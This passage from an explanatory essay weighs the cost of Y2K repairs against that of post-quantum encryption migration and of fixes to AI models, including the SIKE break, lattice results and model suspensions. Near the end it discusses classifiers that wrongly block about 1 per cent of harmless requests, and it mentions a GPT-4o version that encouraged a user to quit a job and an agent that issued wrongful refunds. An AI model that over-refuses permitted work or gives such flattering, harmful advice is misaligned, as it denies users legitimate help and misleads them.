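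Some of the damage came from the repairs themselves. An Australian utility company installed a replacement system that could not issue accurate bills or collect payments. The company ran out of money, and the state government had to rescue it.

### The case against the spending

The main academic critic is John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had publicly doubted the danger in 1999. In *The Y2K scare* (2005), he argues that most of the money was wasted. He would have repaired mission-critical systems in advance and used "fix on failure" for nearly everything else, which means repairing systems only after they break.

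His best evidence comes from countries that did much less. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and most campaigners thought even its work on critical systems inadequate. The US and Australian governments planned to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from some countries they considered unprepared. When the date changed, those countries had no more serious trouble than the US. Small businesses and schools that had done little also reopened normally. In December 1999, Koskinen had warned that some small firms might go out of business, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The challenge of Y2K*.

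Quiggin also thinks that people could have seen this coming. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. No critical system reportedly failed in 1999, so he put the best estimate for 2000 at zero. That inference is too strong, because organisations had repaired many critical systems by then. But some officials doubted the danger beforehand. According to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*, Australia's Treasury thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

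Forecasts were least accurate for embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory machines. In late 1998 and early 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail. The Senate committee says that after tests in the last quarter of 1999, the expected rate was 0.001 per cent. Koskinen put the number of chips in the world at 30 to 50 billion, so the earlier forecast implied at least 600 million failures and the later one at most 500,000.

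Most chips turned out not to use the date. Koskinen gives the example of runway lights, where the computer that controlled the timing needed the date but the chips in the lights did not. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 83 used dates and only about three of those mishandled 2000. Kraft still had a reason to check, because it could not sell food from a production line it had been unable to monitor.

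Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, reported similar findings from Cambridge University three weeks before the date change. In 1998 he had put the chance of serious national disruption at about 5 per cent. The university then surveyed more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, one of which had asked for a new staffroom microwave on Y2K grounds. In *The Millennium Bug*, Anderson (1999) concluded that none of the faults the university had found would have seriously harmed its work, even if everyone had ignored them until January. If an electronic door system failed, for instance, staff could fit an ordinary lock in half an hour.

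Anderson's survey supports fix on failure for an organisation like his university, but the university benefited from other people's repairs. Some of its major equipment, including scanners, would have failed without software patches that the manufacturers had already supplied.

### Why unprepared countries did well

Defenders of the spending say that late starters benefited in the same way. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), backed by the United Nations and the World Bank, reported that repairs cost $1 to $2 per line of code in 1996. Better tools later cut this to a few cents. Late starters also had less to check. Testers took about a year to establish that lifts were safe, and after that nobody else needed to test them.

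Many countries set their clocks back instead of repairing their software. The Senate committee believed most fixes outside the US were done this way. Multinational companies also repaired the systems in their foreign offices and factories and pressured local suppliers. Some countries had little to repair because their power and telephone systems used dials and switches instead of digital controls.

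Quiggin accepts that this last explanation might apply to very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He has a point, but Italy spent more than his account suggests and is not an example of a country that did nothing. Thomas quotes estimates of $2.5 billion for Italy in 1999 and $34 billion for the US. That is about $97 per telephone line in Italy and $195 in the US, using lines as a rough measure of how much technology each country had. The real gap was wider, because these figures cover only 1999 and the US had started earlier.

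Quiggin also asks why Australia should not have waited for others to do the work, as Italy did. That might have been cheaper for Australia, but not every country could have waited, because someone had to test equipment such as lifts.

Governments and companies also had reasons to hide failures. The Senate committee found 32 countries that reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many. Scientific American's *The Glitch That Didn't Steal New Year's* quotes someone in the financial industry who was seeing minor Y2K failures at work and thought fear of lawsuits would keep them out of the news. Surveys before the date change found that more than 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K failures, almost none of them known to the public. Under-reporting can therefore explain the low count of small failures but not the lack of disasters,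 because nobody could have hidden a national power cut.

Quiggin uses the same survey to support his own position. He argues that if companies repaired these failures so quickly that the public never noticed, then fix on failure was working.

### What the evidence can decide

The dispute is narrower than it looks, since Quiggin agrees that organisations had to repair their critical systems. Whether to repair any other system in advance depends on the cost of the work (C), the chance of failure without it (p) and the cost of a failure, including the emergency repair (D). Advance repair pays if

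C < p × D.

Suppose checking a school's door-entry system costs £500, the chance of failure is 10 per cent and a failure would cost £200. The expected loss is £20, so the school should wait. Now suppose a pension system costs £2 million to repair, has an 80 per cent chance of failing and would do £20 million of damage if it failed. The expected loss is £16 million, so the agency should repair it.

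This sum leaves out two dangers of waiting. The first is that many systems may fail in the same week, and there may not be enough programmers to repair them. Quiggin answers that Y2K failures were bound to be spread over time, because accounting years and forward-looking calculations reached 2000 on different dates. The second is that a failure may go unnoticed. Fix on failure works when the fault is obvious, as with a jammed ticket machine, but PathLAN went on producing results that looked normal.

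Tests with the clock set forward are the best evidence of what would have happened without repairs. When Chrysler tried this at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. At a Swedish nuclear plant, the reactor's computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 per cent of its systems would have stopped. These reports mostly come from people who were defending the repairs, but they describe specific faults. Anderson's survey found almost nothing serious, but it covered a very different kind of organisation.

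On this evidence, repairing large systems that depended on dates was a success worth copying. Checking nearly every device with a chip in it was mostly unnecessary, although nobody could be sure of that until engineers had tested enough of them. A better programme would have tested samples early, published the results and stopped checking the types of equipment that had proved safe.

Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was wasted, because organisations did not separate useful spending from waste and most kept their test results private. Scoop's *Survey shows smooth start to the new millennium* reports that none of 275 large New Zealand businesses had a Y2K problem that prevented normal operation, which could mean either that the repairs worked or that there was little to repair.

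Governments did little to settle whether the Year 2000 repairs were worth the cost. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion and published a 17-page report on the work. The President's Council and the Senate committee both judged efforts they had promoted. In *Y2K*, a retrospective written 25 years later, Quiggin found almost no peer-reviewed work on the costs and benefits and did not expect the argument to end. In CBS News' *Poll*, conducted at the time, 63 per cent of Americans credited the repairs for the lack of problems, and 32 per cent thought the problems had never been serious.

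Quiggin attributes the spending to how people expected to be blamed. A manager who did too little could lose a lawsuit, while one who did too much could say the repairs had worked. Koskinen's defence of the spending fits this explanation. He said that after a major failure, no executive could have answered, "Look how much money I saved by not fixing it right."

### Paying to replace encryption

In July 2024 the White House estimated that moving the federal government's priority systems to post-quantum encryption would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate excluded national security systems and came before the 2026 order that made the main deadline earlier, which may force agencies to replace some equipment sooner than planned. If this estimate grew as much as the first Y2K estimate did, the cost would reach about $27 billion. It may not grow that much, but in both cases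 officials had to estimate the cost before agencies had finished their inventories.

If sceptics such as Cook are right and useful quantum computers never arrive, much of this spending will have protected nobody. Agencies would still have newer equipment and better records of their systems, as they did after Y2K. The decision has to rest on how likely such a machine is and how much harm it would do, because waiting for a failure would be too late for records that someone has already copied.

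The incentives also differ from those of the 1990s. A hospital may not learn until the 2040s that an attacker copied its records in 2029, and by then the manager who postponed the work will probably have retired. Managers therefore have more reason to spend too little than too much. Ivezic adds that executives who remember Y2K as a false alarm may dismiss the warning about quantum computers too.

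### When the replacement weakens

Organisations also risk paying for a replacement that later turns out to be weak. SIKE, a candidate method for two computers to establish a shared key, attracted interest because its keys were small. Its security depended on the difficulty of finding a hidden route between two elliptic curves. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium found an attack that recovered the key by combining a theorem from 1997 with extra points on the curves. SIKE's public keys contained these points because the two computers needed them to arrive at the same secret.

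An organisation that had replaced its elliptic-curve encryption with SIKE alone would have spent money and ended up less safe, because an ordinary computer can break SIKE, while breaking elliptic-curve encryption takes a powerful quantum computer. The hybrids described earlier prevent this outcome.

The lattice results of November 2026 are a different kind of threat. Anthropic published four papers, three of which support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm for certain problems on structured lattices, which have a regular pattern that allows smaller keys. The algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time, so its work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. For a problem of size n = 1,024, an algorithm that takes n<sup>3</sup> steps needs 2<sup>30</sup>, one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> needs 2<sup>1,024</sup>,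 and a quasi-polynomial one might need 2<sup>100</sup>.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, assessed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026). The panel found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, but it expects the attack to improve and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum methods. That assessment is compatible with both NIST's continued confidence and Anthropic's long-run doubts, since an attack that is harmless now can still be a reason to prepare a substitute.

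The advice to continue also makes sense if the attack improves. In its present form the attack needs a quantum computer, so an organisation that had moved to ML-KEM would be about as exposed as one that had stayed with RSA. It would have wasted money, but it would not have made itself easier to attack with an ordinary computer. A hybrid would not help, because a quantum computer could also break the elliptic-curve half. The organisation would need a method based on different mathematics. In March 2025 NIST chose one, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM.

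A budget for the move to post-quantum encryption should therefore allow for a second move. Suppose crypto-agility adds $2 million to an agency's costs now and would cut the cost of a later replacement from $10 million to $1 million. The extra spending saves money on average if the chance of needing that replacement is more than about 22 per cent (2 ÷ 9).

### Who pays for an AI fix

The losses from an AI fix often fall on people who had no part in the decision. When a model goes offline, the developer loses sales and its customers lose the service, as Fable 5's customers did for 19 days. If a government orders the suspension, the officials bear almost none of these losses.

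Suppose the furniture retailer's agent handles 500 conversations a day and staff can do the same work for £4 a conversation. A 19-day suspension would cost the retailer £38,000. The retailer's acceptance test suggested that wrongful refunds might cost at most about £1,000 a month, so for this fault a full shutdown would cost far more than the harm. Cancelling the payment credential would be enough. The calculation would be different for a customer whose agent can damage something valuable, and a developer that suspends a model for everyone cannot choose the best option for each customer.

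The harm from blocking harmless requests is easier to overlook, because the developer's logs show how many attacks were stopped, but programmers who rephrase their blocked questions may never complain. Suppose a programming service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A new classifier stops 99 of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of everything else, or about 10,000 requests, which is roughly 100 for each attack it stops. If each wrongly blocked request takes up three minutes of a programmer's time, the total is 500 hours a day. That could be worthwhile if one attack might shut down a hospital, but may not be if the attackers can get the same help from another model.

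When a model is replaced, deployers also have to pay to adapt and retest their applications. A small firm that uses the model through a supplier may bear this cost even if the fault never affected it.

Leaving a fault in place can also harm outsiders. In *A precautionary tale*, Phillimore and Davison (2002) found it striking that governments and corporations championed precaution over Y2K while routinely opposing it for global warming. One likely reason is that a company that ignored the date bug would have damaged its own business. With AI, the victim of a scam or a cyberattack may have no connection to the developer or the deployer, so neither has as strong a reason to pay for prevention. It is therefore risky to let companies alone decide which fixes are worth paying for.

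### Records for a later reader

After Y2K, critics and defenders had to argue from outcomes because few organisations had published what they expected, found and spent. AI developers and regulators could avoid this by keeping a record of each major fix, starting before they make it.

| Record | What a later reader could learn from it |
|---|---|
| The harm expected, its likelihood and the date of the forecast | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time, even if the forecast proved wrong |
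| Tests of the same task on other available models | Whether the fix took anything away from attackers |
| The faulty version and a set of test requests | What would have happened without the fix |
| Harmless requests blocked, hours offline and work for deployers | What the fix cost, and who paid |
| Attempts to use the fault before and after the fix | Whether anyone was exploiting it |

Keeping the faulty version allows a test like setting a computer's clock forward. A comment on the forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* suggests that this test was decisive in the 1990s because anyone could see what would happen to their own systems if they did nothing. A developer can likewise run a withdrawn model on a private computer, give it the same requests as the repaired one and compare the answers. The comparison would not show how people acted on those answers. For example, OpenAI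 could show that the April 2025 version of GPT-4o encouraged an imaginary user to quit a job, but not how many real users would have quit.

A developer can also measure false alarms by running a new classifier for a while without letting it block anything, then having people review a sample of its recorded decisions. This is suitable only when the possible harm is small. For a dangerous fault, the developer should block first and review a sample of the blocked requests afterwards.

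Someone also has to want to know whether the fix was unnecessary. Quiggin points to the Catholic Church, which once had an official, the "devil's advocate", who presented the evidence against proposed saints. An AI company or regulator could assign one person to argue against each major fix and write down what they expect to happen without it. Another person would argue for the fix and write down their own prediction, and an outside reviewer could compare both predictions with the records a year later.

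Some of these records are kept only briefly. Under Anthropic's 30-day limit, Fable 5 conversations from the four days before the June 2026 suspension could have been deleted by mid-July. An order to suspend a model should also require the developer to preserve such conversations securely until a reviewer has examined them.
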